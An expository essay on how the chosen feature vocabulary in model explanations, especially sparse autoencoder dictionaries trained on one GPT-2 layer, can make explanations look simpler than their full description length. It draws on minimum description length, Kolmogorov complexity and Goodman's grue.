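# How the chosen feature vocabulary makes model explanations look simpler than they are

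## What an explanation's vocabulary is and how to count its cost

A machine-learning model computes its outputs by arithmetic on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell why it made a prediction by reading them. Researchers therefore write explanations, which are shorter accounts of how a model behaves in general or why it gave a particular answer. An explanation may be a few if-then rules, a ranking of input features by importance, a diagram of the internal parts that perform a task (a circuit), or an English sentence.

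*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) defines an explanation as a simple model, picture or text that approximates a more complex model and lies in an "interpretable feature space". This space is the explanation's vocabulary, the set of features, concepts or conditions used to state it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines a vocabulary more formally, as a fixed list of symbols plus a rule that gives each symbol a meaning. With the symbols "small", "round" and "and", a reader might score an object 0.3 for small and 0.9 for round, then multiply to get 0.27 for "small and round". The definition also requires that each word have the same meaning in the model as it has for the reader, and that the output be fixed once the words' values are fixed. If a classifier labels an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the photograph's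 background should not change the label.

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the model. Herman measures it by ordinary accuracy, for example the mean squared error between the explanation's outputs and the model's. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish fidelity to the model's outputs alone from fidelity that also requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. An explanation can match the outputs well while describing a procedure that the model never runs.

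### Three vocabularies in common use

For any one input, a layer of a neural network holds a list of activations, one per neuron. The neurons are the basis, meaning the set of units used to describe the layer's activity. They are often a poor basis because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes which latents are on and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to approximate the original activity. The latents that are on for an input are its active features, and L0 is the average number of active features per input.

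A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has its vocabulary built in. Given a photograph of a bird, it scores named concepts such as wing colour or beak shape, then predicts the species from those scores, usually by a weighted sum. The few concepts with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The names come from people or a language model. A neural network computes the scores, and it may be as hard to interpret as any other.

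Decision trees and rule lists work with yes-or-no conditions, but much data is numeric. Binarisation converts each number into yes-or-no answers by comparing it with chosen thresholds. For example, an age of 43 becomes "yes" for "over 40" and "no" for "over 60". The resulting tree may be tiny and easy to read, but a person or program had to choose 40 and 60 before the tree was built.

### What the usual measures count

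The usual measure of simplicity is the number of rules or leaves for trees and rule lists, L0 for SAEs, the number of nodes for circuits, and the average number of concepts used to predict a class (the number of effective concepts, or NEC) for CBMs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) counts concepts per explanation and takes its targets, at most 32 and preferably 8, from an earlier user study.

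Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a smoother measure for explanations that give each input feature an importance score. They divide the size of each score by the total and take the entropy of the resulting proportions. The entropy is zero, the minimum, when all the importance is on one feature, and the natural logarithm of d, the maximum, when it is spread evenly over d features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this formula.

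All of these measures count the features an explanation uses but ignore how complex each feature is. With the same importance scores, the entropy is the same whether each of the d features is a raw pixel or the output of its own large neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, classify L0 as a measure of "parsimony", the counting of entities, and note the weakness that a count treats a very complex object and a very simple one as one entity each. They distinguish parsimony from two other kinds of simplicity, the length of a description in bits and the length of the shortest program that would generate it.

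*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, uses the term covariate complexity for the complexity of the features themselves. This criterion favours a few high-level concepts over many granular ones. That preference makes sense if the goal is to make explanations easy to read, but not if it is to reveal hidden computation, because high-level concepts usually require the most computation.

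### Bits and the full cost

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. To single out one item among D, with no item likelier than another, one can halve the list again and again, and this takes log₂ D questions: 3 for a list of eight, 10 for a list of 1,024, about 20 for a million. So words from a large dictionary cost more per use. An explanation with five words from a list of 32 takes 25 bits. An explanation with three words from a dictionary of a million takes about 60. By a count of words the second is simpler, and in bits it is more than twice as long. (For SAEs the same term appears once per active latent, next to the bits for the latent's strength.)

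From 1978 on, Jorma Rissanen developed description length into a method of inference called minimum description length. In its simplest form, which Grünwald sets out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, one picks the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with the hypothesis's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this two-part code as a message in which Alice sends a model, then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the data exactly. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to send but leaves large deviations to correct, while a polynomial that runs through all n points leaves nothing to correct but needs n coefficients. The shortest message usually comes from a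 curve of intermediate complexity.

For an explanation, the model's own behaviour takes the place of the data. Splitting the hypothesis into the words and what someone states in them gives the full cost:

$$L(\text{vocabulary}) + L(\text{explanation given vocabulary}) + L(\text{errors given both})$$

The usual measures approximate the middle term and omit the others. The last term measures fidelity in bits. If an explanation covers 256 possible inputs and gets 4 of them wrong, there are about 175 million ways to place the 4 mistakes, so identifying them takes about 27 bits, plus a few to specify that there are four. An explanation that is wrong on half of the inputs needs about 252 bits of correction, and a bare list of all the answers needs only 256, so the explanation explains almost nothing, however short it is.

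Gauderis and colleagues prefer to set a tolerance for error first and then look for the least complex explanation within it. This is reasonable for a network, since the explanation can be checked against the network's true behaviour. They also divide complexity into two parts. The first is the length of the description of the model's components and their wiring. The second is the effort of connecting those components to ideas a person already has, which varies from person to person and which a bit count doesn't measure. A new decomposition can reduce the first and increase the second, in which case the explanation has improved only if the reduction exceeds the increase.

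The more often a vocabulary is used, the less its own description length matters. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a two-part code in which the sender transmits the active latents for each input and, once, the decoder that turns them back into activations. The decoder's description length is fixed, while that of the latents grows with the data, so the paper lets the latents dominate the total for large datasets. This is fair for a dictionary used on billions of words of text, but it would not be for an explanation of one loan refusal.

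Their count picks out a sensible vocabulary in at least one small case. They trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The latents in the widest dictionaries looked like whole digits from the training data, and those in the narrowest looked like small fragments or dense smears. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

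### Odd parity of eight bits

Suppose a model has eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of them are 1. Suppose also that the explanation has to be an OR of ANDs over the raw inputs, the form of an ordinary set of if-then rules. Each rule lists conditions, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0", and the output is 1 if every condition in at least one rule holds.

The shortest such explanation has 128 terms with 8 conditions in each, or 1,024 conditions in all. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives a short argument for this. If a term left out x₃, flipping x₃ in an odd input that satisfies the term would leave the formula's output at 1, even though the number of ones would now be even and the output should be 0. The same applies to every other input, so each term must mention all eight and match exactly one of the 256 possible combinations. Since half of those have an odd number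 of ones, the formula needs 128 terms. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (2022) has the same result for an AND of ORs, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) has a machine-checked proof for the OR of ANDs.

If we add the word "odd" to the vocabulary, the explanation shrinks to one condition, "output 1 if the number of ones is odd", even though the model hasn't changed.

The length of the explanation should include the definition of "odd". If the language has exclusive-or, a connective that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, the definition is a chain of eight inputs joined by seven exclusive-ors. Naming the inputs takes 3 bits each, or 24 in total, and the connectives add little. If the language has only AND, OR and NOT, each exclusive-or can be written as "a and not b, or b and not a", which has four conditions. With a name for each intermediate result, the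 seven steps need 28 conditions. The one-condition explanation leaves these out, but even the full definition needs 996 fewer conditions than the raw rules. The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. For twenty inputs, the raw rules need over ten million conditions and the chain needs 76. The chain is shorter because its small steps capture a real regularity in parity that an OR of ANDs cannot express briefly.

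We could define a word with no regularity behind it by tossing a coin for each of the 256 possible inputs and calling an input "blick" if the coin lands heads. A model that outputs 1 on the blick inputs also has an explanation with one condition. But the definition of "blick" is very likely just the 256-bit list of tosses. Any fixed language has too few short descriptions to cover all the possible lists, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Every measure that counts words used gives "odd" and "blick" the same score, and only the first term of the full cost distinguishes them.

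### How much depends on the language

The length of the definition of "odd" depended on whether the language came with exclusive-or. Does any count of bits then just reflect somebody's choice of language? The classical answer comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and stops. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s that for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

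$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

This is the invariance theorem. The main idea of its proof is that an interpreter for B, written once in A, can be put in front of any program in B, and the result runs in A. The constant is the length of this interpreter or of the one for A written in B, whichever is longer. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses Lisp and Python as the two languages. In the parity example, the four conditions that spell out exclusive-or serve as the interpreter.

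The theorem puts no limit on how large c is. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes changing an ordinary language so that one very short program runs a long program of one's choosing. The new language is still general-purpose, but the long program's output is now among the simplest strings. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that some machine will do this for any given string, and that the choice of machine is a fundamental problem for short strings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Kolmogorov supposed reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is small for a long file, but it is larger than an entire explanation of 25 or 60 bits, and even the complete table of an eight-input function has only 256 bits.

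Grünwald answers the charge that description length is arbitrary by pointing out that one may not use just any code. Later versions of the method measure the richness of a family of hypotheses by roughly how many distinguishable hypotheses it contains, which does not depend on how they are written down. He adds that the simple form of this works for a finite number of well-behaved families. Explanations in newly coined words do not seem to fit that description well. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025), which studies description lengths for transformers, the networks behind language models, still finds considerable freedom in how one specifies a two-part code. The remaining honest options are to choose the language before looking at the model or to count the language's special words as part of the explanation's length.

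### Grue, and words that fit the world

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" raised this problem earlier. In the version given in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002), an object is grue if it is green and the date is before 2050, or if it is blue and the date is later. It is bleen if it is blue before 2050 or green afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2050 and blue after that". But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would state the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue" and the first as "all emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen after that", so the second would seem simpler. Sober applies this point to description length. Which statement is shorter depends on which predicates the language has, and stipulating a language only raises the question of why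 that one was chosen.

Goodman's answer was that people have used "green" in far more past predictions. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone has said about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he ranked one property as more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties. He used this ranking in his account of the laws of nature, which he took to be the truths in the system that best combines simplicity with information. Without some restriction on predicates, a trivial system would win. Let "F" apply to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. Then "everything is F" is a theory with one short axiom that settles every fact.

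Lewis's ranking, like the full cost, measures the length of a definition in some privileged terms. For emeralds, most people will accept green as one of those terms, but nobody has a list of them for a neural network's activations, where neurons, learned latents and human concepts are all candidates. The realist may still be right that some vocabularies fit a model better than others, and parity is a case where one plainly does. But we have to establish that a vocabulary fits, by showing that it reduces the full cost across many inputs or that it succeeds on new ones.

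### Where complexity can go

Sober gives an example from psychology of how a theory can look simpler when its complexity has only moved elsewhere. Egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own benefit, posits one kind of ultimate desire where its rival posits two, so it looks simpler. But to account for kindness, it must also assume that people have an extra set of beliefs, that helping others will benefit them. In explanations of models, complexity can move to four such places.

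The number of words in the dictionary is one part of an explanation's complexity. A bigger dictionary allows shorter explanations. In the limit, the dictionary is a copy of the data, with an entry for every possible input. Each input then needs exactly one word, so L0 is 1, the lowest it can be while still describing anything.

The program that computes the words' values also adds to the vocabulary's complexity. "Striped" is one concept in a CBM's explanation, but its score may come from a network with millions of parameters. The word adds no complexity for a reader who already knows what stripes are, but the model uses the network's output, which may not track stripes or may track other things as well.

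Choosing features from a large pool can also add complexity to an explanation. Suppose there are twenty photographs, each of a cat or a dog, and a million yes-or-no features filled in by a random number generator. Each feature has a one in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of matching all twenty labels, so on average about one of them will. An explanation using only that feature would fit every label with a single condition. But specifying which of the million features it was takes about 20 bits, as many as writing down the twenty labels. Choosing thresholds for binarisation adds complexity in the same way. A column with 1,000 distinct values allows 999 cuts, so each cut point that someone chose by looking at the labels adds about 10 bits that the size of the tree doesn't include.

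The last thing to count is what the vocabulary leaves out. An SAE's latents recover the activations only approximately, a short rule list misses some cases, and a circuit omits most of the network. The missing part belongs in the error term, and its size depends on which inputs are tested, since an explanation can be accurate on typical data and poor elsewhere.

Few researchers compute all of this in bits, and it is often unclear how to do so for the program that computes a concept. A simpler check is a random-vocabulary control, which repeats the explanation with meaningless words, or on an untrained model, to see how much of its success remains. The control has to use the same vocabulary size and fitting procedure as the original. If random words do nearly as well, the meaning of the original words contributed little, and the success came from having many words to choose from or a flexible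 procedure for combining them. A large gap shows that the original words carry information that random ones lack, but not that this information matches their names. The complexity of computing the original words also still has to be counted.

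## One layer of GPT-2 described with eight dictionary sizes

GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it has a running list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on this list at layer 8. They used 300 million tokens of web text and the same sparsity penalty each time, and changed only the dictionary size, from 768 latents to 98,304.

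For an activation vector x and a dictionary of m latents, an SAE computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

In the encoder, the function σ sets most of m weighted sums to zero, which leaves the list f of latent strengths. Each latent's direction in the decoder is a list of 768 numbers. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to minimise

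$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

where S is a sparsity penalty, commonly the sum of the strengths, and λ sets how much error one unit of sparsity is worth. (Some designs add a third term to revive latents that never switch on.) The loss has no term for m. In the language of the full cost, training trades the explanation against its errors and treats the vocabulary as free.

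| Latents | Active latents (L0) | Squared error | Numbers in the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.6 million |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 1.2 million |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 2.4 million |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 4.7 million |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 9.4 million |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 18.9 million |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 37.7 million |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 75.5 million |

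L0 stays between 42 and 44 from 6,144 latents up, while the squared error falls by 30%. Leask and colleagues also replaced the real activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of GPT-2's predictive performance remained, on a scale where zeros in place of the activations score 0% and the real activations score 100%. The 6,144-latent SAE preserved 96.5% and the largest one 98.0%. On the usual chart of error against L0, the largest SAE is the best because it has lower error at about the same L0.

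The better fit came from extra vocabulary. The largest decoder has 98,304 × 768, or about 75 million, parameters, which is 61% of the number in the whole model. The encoder has about the same number, so this SAE is larger than GPT-2 small, although it describes the activity of only one layer. A description can be longer than its object and still be easier to read, but "about 44 features per token" is a short description only for somebody who already has the dictionary.

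### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of dictionary size with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent. The reconstruction is the same, but L0, the number of active latents, falls from two to one.

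The amount of information hasn't changed. Picking a colour out of three takes log₂ 3 bits, about 1.58, and picking a shape takes the same again. Picking one combination out of nine takes

$$\log_2 9 = \log_2 3^2 = 2\log_2 3 \approx 3.17$$

bits. There are half as many words and each carries twice as much. In general, k attributes with v values each need either kv latents with k of them active or vᵏ latents with one active, and the choice takes k log₂ v bits either way. Five attributes with ten values each need 50 latents or 100,000. With directions of 768 numbers, the first decoder has 38,400 numbers and the second has 77 million, about the size of the largest one in the table. L0 falls from 5 to 1.

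Training pushes towards the compound latents. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength 1. Representing them with two latents adds 2 to the sum of strengths. SAE designers who use that sum as the penalty usually fix every direction's length at one, so a single "blue square" latent pointing along the diagonal has strength √2, about 1.41. Using this latent instead of the two separate ones reduces the penalty by about 30% and keeps the error at zero.

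The nine-latent dictionary is also worse for stating rules. "The model treats blue things differently" involves one latent in the six-latent dictionary, but three in the nine-latent one. With five attributes of ten values each, a rule about one value would involve 10,000 compound latents. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the six latents could still describe one that appeared later, but the larger dictionary would have no latent for it.

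### The cost of naming a latent

Ayonrinde and colleagues give a bound that does charge for a large dictionary. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each strength, one activation takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

They apply it to publicly released SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with about 65 of 25,000 latents active per token. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, so the SAE seems to compress them nearly fourfold.

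They call the comparison slightly unfair because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, but this understates the problem. An ideal code with the same 7% error needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, for each of the 768 numbers if they vary independently and equally, and fewer bits if they don't. That makes at most 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's 1,405. About 300 of the SAE's bits encode the order in which the sender lists the 65 latents, which doesn't matter. The SAE's description may therefore still be shorter, depending on how unequal the variances are, but most of the fourfold saving comes from tolerating error.

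Their third example is the sparse extreme, a dictionary in which every possible activation has its own latent and L0 is 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the sequences are 128 tokens long, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences, and naming one takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the description length as 13,993 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. But their formula adds the 7 bits for the strength to the 1,999 for the name, which gives about 2,006. That is still more than the SAE's 1,405 bits, but it makes the one-latent code much shorter than the dense one, and the one-latent code has no error.

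A lookup table does even better if it only has to cover the training data. Leask and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens. A dictionary with one latent for each of those tokens needs 28 bits to name a latent, or 35 bits to give its strength as well. The 35 bits are a fortieth of the SAE's figure. The best explanation of these activations is therefore a list of them, by any count that leaves out the dictionary. The advantage disappears when the dictionary is counted, because the list has a row of 768 numbers for each token, and each row takes 5,376 bits at the same precision.

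Ayonrinde and colleagues' reason for setting the dictionary aside, that its length is constant, holds for an SAE of fixed size but not for the lookup table, which grows with the data. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the term in and divide it by the number of tokens N that the dictionary serves:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(\text{strengths}) + L(\text{error}) + \frac{1}{N}L(\text{dictionary})$$

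The first term is the number of bits needed to say which k of the G dictionary entries are active. For an ordinary SAE, the dictionary term is roughly ½ log₂ N bits for every number in the decoder, where N is the number of tokens. For 300 million tokens, the largest GPT-2 dictionary adds 3.5 bits per token, which is negligible next to the hundreds of bits for the latents. For a single passage of 128 tokens, the same dictionary adds two million bits per token.

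Someone reading one explanation is closer to the second case, because they need the meanings of only the 44 or so latents active on that input, not of all 98,304. But somebody has to supply those meanings, and each one is a claim about when the latent is active across the whole training text. The reader also can't easily tell whether a neighbouring latent with a slightly different meaning would have fitted just as well, and a dictionary of 98,304 has far more such neighbours than one of 768.

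Other researchers count different things. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, assume that sender and receiver agreed on the SAE's parameters beforehand, so the parameters add nothing to the length of the message, which they measure by L0 alone. By contrast, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the training objective for each dictionary entry in use.

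Even if the bits needed to describe the dictionary aren't counted, the eight GPT-2 SAEs don't keep giving shorter descriptions as they grow. Each doubling adds one bit to the name of every active latent, or about 44 bits per token. It also reduces the error, which saves bits, and Fel and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how many. Sending a component of the error with variance λ to within a fixed tolerance δ takes ½ log₂(λ/δ) bits. If the error shrinks by the same proportion in all 768 dimensions, the four doublings from 6,144 to 98,304 latents save about 61, 52, 52 and 33 bits. The first three save more bits than they add, and the last saves fewer. On this estimate, the SAE with 49,152 latents gives the shortest description, although the largest SAE has the lowest error. A code that used the latents' unequal frequencies could change which size is best, and the best size would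 be smaller for a reader who doesn't need the error reduced beyond a certain point.

In Ayonrinde and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, descriptions took the fewest bits at an intermediate dictionary width for the same reason. With narrow dictionaries, many latents were active, and most of the bits recorded their strengths. With wider dictionaries, fewer latents were active, but each took more bits to name, until the extra bits for naming exceeded those saved by having fewer active latents.

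### New latents and compound latents

Some of the extra latents in a larger SAE describe things that a smaller one misses, and others describe things it already covers. Leask and colleagues invented a procedure called SAE stitching to tell them apart. They compare the direction of a latent from the larger SAE with every direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Then they insert the latent into the smaller SAE. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added missing information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice.

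For GPT-2, latents with a similarity below about 0.7 usually reduce the error. The paper calls these novel latents, and it calls those above 0.7, which usually increase the error, reconstruction latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents has 657 novel ones relative to the SAE with 768, and inserting them all reduces the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

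The best argument for large dictionaries is that inserting their latents into small ones sometimes helps, which wouldn't happen if they only renamed what the small ones already contained. Leask and colleagues also compared two SAEs of equal size and found a match with similarity above 0.7 for 94% of the latents, so retraining alone doesn't produce that many novel latents. They repeated the stitching on two SAEs for Google's larger Gemma 2 2B and again found both kinds of latent, though with the threshold at 0.4. The threshold is a convenience, since the similarities form a continuum and some latents on each side behave like those on the other.

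Reconstruction latents have to replace the latents they resemble in the smaller SAE, rather than be added beside them. Stitching makes this swap one connected group at a time, and L0 almost always goes down. Sometimes a group consists of one old latent and two more specific new ones, a pattern called feature splitting that researchers at Anthropic had described in 2023. In one of their examples, a latent for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) split in a larger SAE into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. In other groups, a new latent resembles several old ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

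Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training an SAE on another SAE's dictionary. Their meta-SAE represents each of the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs as a sum of about four meta-latents from a list of 2,304. One latent responds to Albert Einstein, and its meta-latents include ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words that begin with a capital E. The latent for rugby has meta-latents for sports, references to Ireland and words beginning with R, among others, and the meta-latents of the one for the Android operating system include one for Californian cities.

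The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the directions. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five latent descriptions they belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. This is good evidence that the meta-latents are related in meaning to the latent. But it doesn't show that they together make up the latent's meaning, because one meta-latent description that shares a topic with the right answer would often be enough to pick it over four random alternatives. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the meta-SAE decomposes only decoder weights, without any test of whether GPT-2 uses the meta-latents.

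At 8 bits per number, the meta-SAE's decoder and the list of which meta-latents make up each latent take about 18 million bits. Explaining 55% of the variance saves a little over half a bit on each of the 37.7 million numbers in the original dictionary, or about 22 million bits (assuming again that the remaining error has the same proportion everywhere). Defining the larger vocabulary in terms of the smaller one therefore saves only about 4 million bits overall. Such definitions connect the Einstein latent with Germany and science, but they leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the latents from one another.

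### When a split is worth it

Ayonrinde and colleagues worked out when a compound latent reduces the description length for two yes-or-no features, A and B. Without splitting, there are two latents, and the description length is H(p_A) + H(p_B), where H(p) is the average number of bits needed to say whether something with probability p has occurred. With splitting, there are three mutually exclusive latents, for A alone, B alone, and both. Splitting always reduces L0 by the probability that A and B occur together, because that case now activates one latent instead of two. But the description length becomes the sum of three such terms, which may be higher or lower than before.

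Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, and their two latents are split into three, for A alone, B alone, and both together. If A and B are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the split lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 bits to 0.954. If they coincide on 8% of inputs, L0 falls to 0.12 and the description length to 0.685 bits. So a compound latent shortens the description when its parts usually occur together, but L0 favours the split in both cases.

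(The calculation encodes each latent separately. A code that handled A and B jointly would need the same number of bits with either vocabulary. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out deliberately, because they think people can only make use of latents that they can understand one at a time.)

A sparsity penalty can cause latents to split even when the data contain no finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, who generated data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the data had only two features by construction. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents, over nearly the whole range of penalty weights they tried. This is close to a random-vocabulary control. It shows that finer latents in a larger dictionary are not evidence that the model makes finer distinctions.

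Features that vary continuously raise a similar difficulty. InceptionV1, an image classifier, represents the orientation of curves, which runs through a full circle, and an SAE divides the circle into slices with a separate latent for each. Fel and colleagues replaced single directions with blocks of several directions. One block covered every orientation, with its activation indicating that a curve was present and its coordinates giving the orientation. On DINOv3, a newer image model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at every dictionary size tested, and the shortest descriptions in the main comparison used blocks of two to four dimensions. Much of the saving came from naming fewer things. Description length changes little near its minima, and Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than the exact number.

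In feature absorption, a latent's meaning acquires exceptions. Shi and colleagues take their example from Chanin and colleagues, who studied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to mean "this word begins with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had a separate latent that also carried the first-letter information. Deleting the "short" latent at that word cut the model's preference for the correct letter by more than 6 units, while deleting any other latent changed it by less than half a unit.

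The sparsity penalty causes this. Whenever "short" is present, "begins with S" is present too, so an accurate description activates two latents. If the "short" latent's direction includes the S information, activating that latent alone gives the same reconstruction with a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 35%, increasing with dictionary size and with sparsity. The rates depend on several hand-set thresholds and come from a single spelling task. Still, an accurate definition of such a latent would read "begins with S, except for", followed by a list, and neither L0 nor the dictionary size measures the length of that list.

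Narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault. An SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. Mencattini and colleagues prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that whenever the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts in this way, an SAE with one concept per latent must use more active latents to reach the same error. In their account, the number of extra active latents depends on how often the concepts occur together.

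### Dictionaries with levels

If broad and narrow concepts both matter, an SAE could keep both. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare two ways of encoding "animal" and "bird". An ordinary SAE tends to learn "bird" and "animal that isn't a bird", which are never active together. A hierarchical code first records whether there is an animal, and encodes whether it is a bird only if there is one. Suppose half of the inputs contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. The ordinary SAE has an L0 of 0.5 and takes 1.62 bits per input, while the hierarchical code has an L0 of 0.75 and takes 1.5 bits. The hierarchical code is shorter and keeps a general feature for animals, but it has the worse L0.

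Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to train such a dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must progressively longer initial stretches of the list, up to the full dictionary. This encourages broad features at the start of the list and specific ones later. A broad latent can't easily omit the word "short" and rely on a later latent to represent it, because the first level has to work without the later latents. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), these SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other designs in tests on Gemma 2 2B, with competitive reconstruction. The same paper notes that they take more computation to train and don't guarantee the same features between training runs.

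*Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical SAEs don't identify which narrow latent belongs under which broad one, and that matching latents by the similarity of their directions can pair features that aren't parent and child. Shi and colleagues make the more basic objection that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one afterwards doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Is there a right dictionary?

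Leask and colleagues define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others). They argue that SAEs don't find such a set, but leave open whether one exists. Stitching shows that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that the latents in larger ones aren't atomic.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list. They prove that if the features are distinct enough to be recoverable and occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no dictionary of any size can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and any dictionary smaller than the true list needs at least 2K. Under these conditions, researchers would not be able to keep reducing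 the number of active features by enlarging the dictionary.

The colour-and-shape example is consistent with this, even though its nine latents do with one active feature what six do with two, because blue and square don't vary in strength there. Each is either fully present or absent. If their strengths could change independently, so that there were pale blue squares and lopsided ones, the activations for blue squares would fill a plane, and a single "blue square" latent would cover only one line in it. Whether compound latents can match separate ones without losing accuracy therefore depends on how independently a model's features vary in strength, which can be measured.

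Peng and colleagues also prove that, as imperfect dictionaries grow, they should recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, at the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For directions found with principal component analysis, an older method, the overlap was mostly near 1% and never above 15%.

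They found broad features that split and later came back. The latent that best detected words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. But they had allowed the larger SAEs more active latents, 128 instead of 32. When they gave the smaller SAEs more active latents too, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the nearly constant L0 that makes the larger GPT-2 SAEs look efficient may also fill their dictionaries with compounds.

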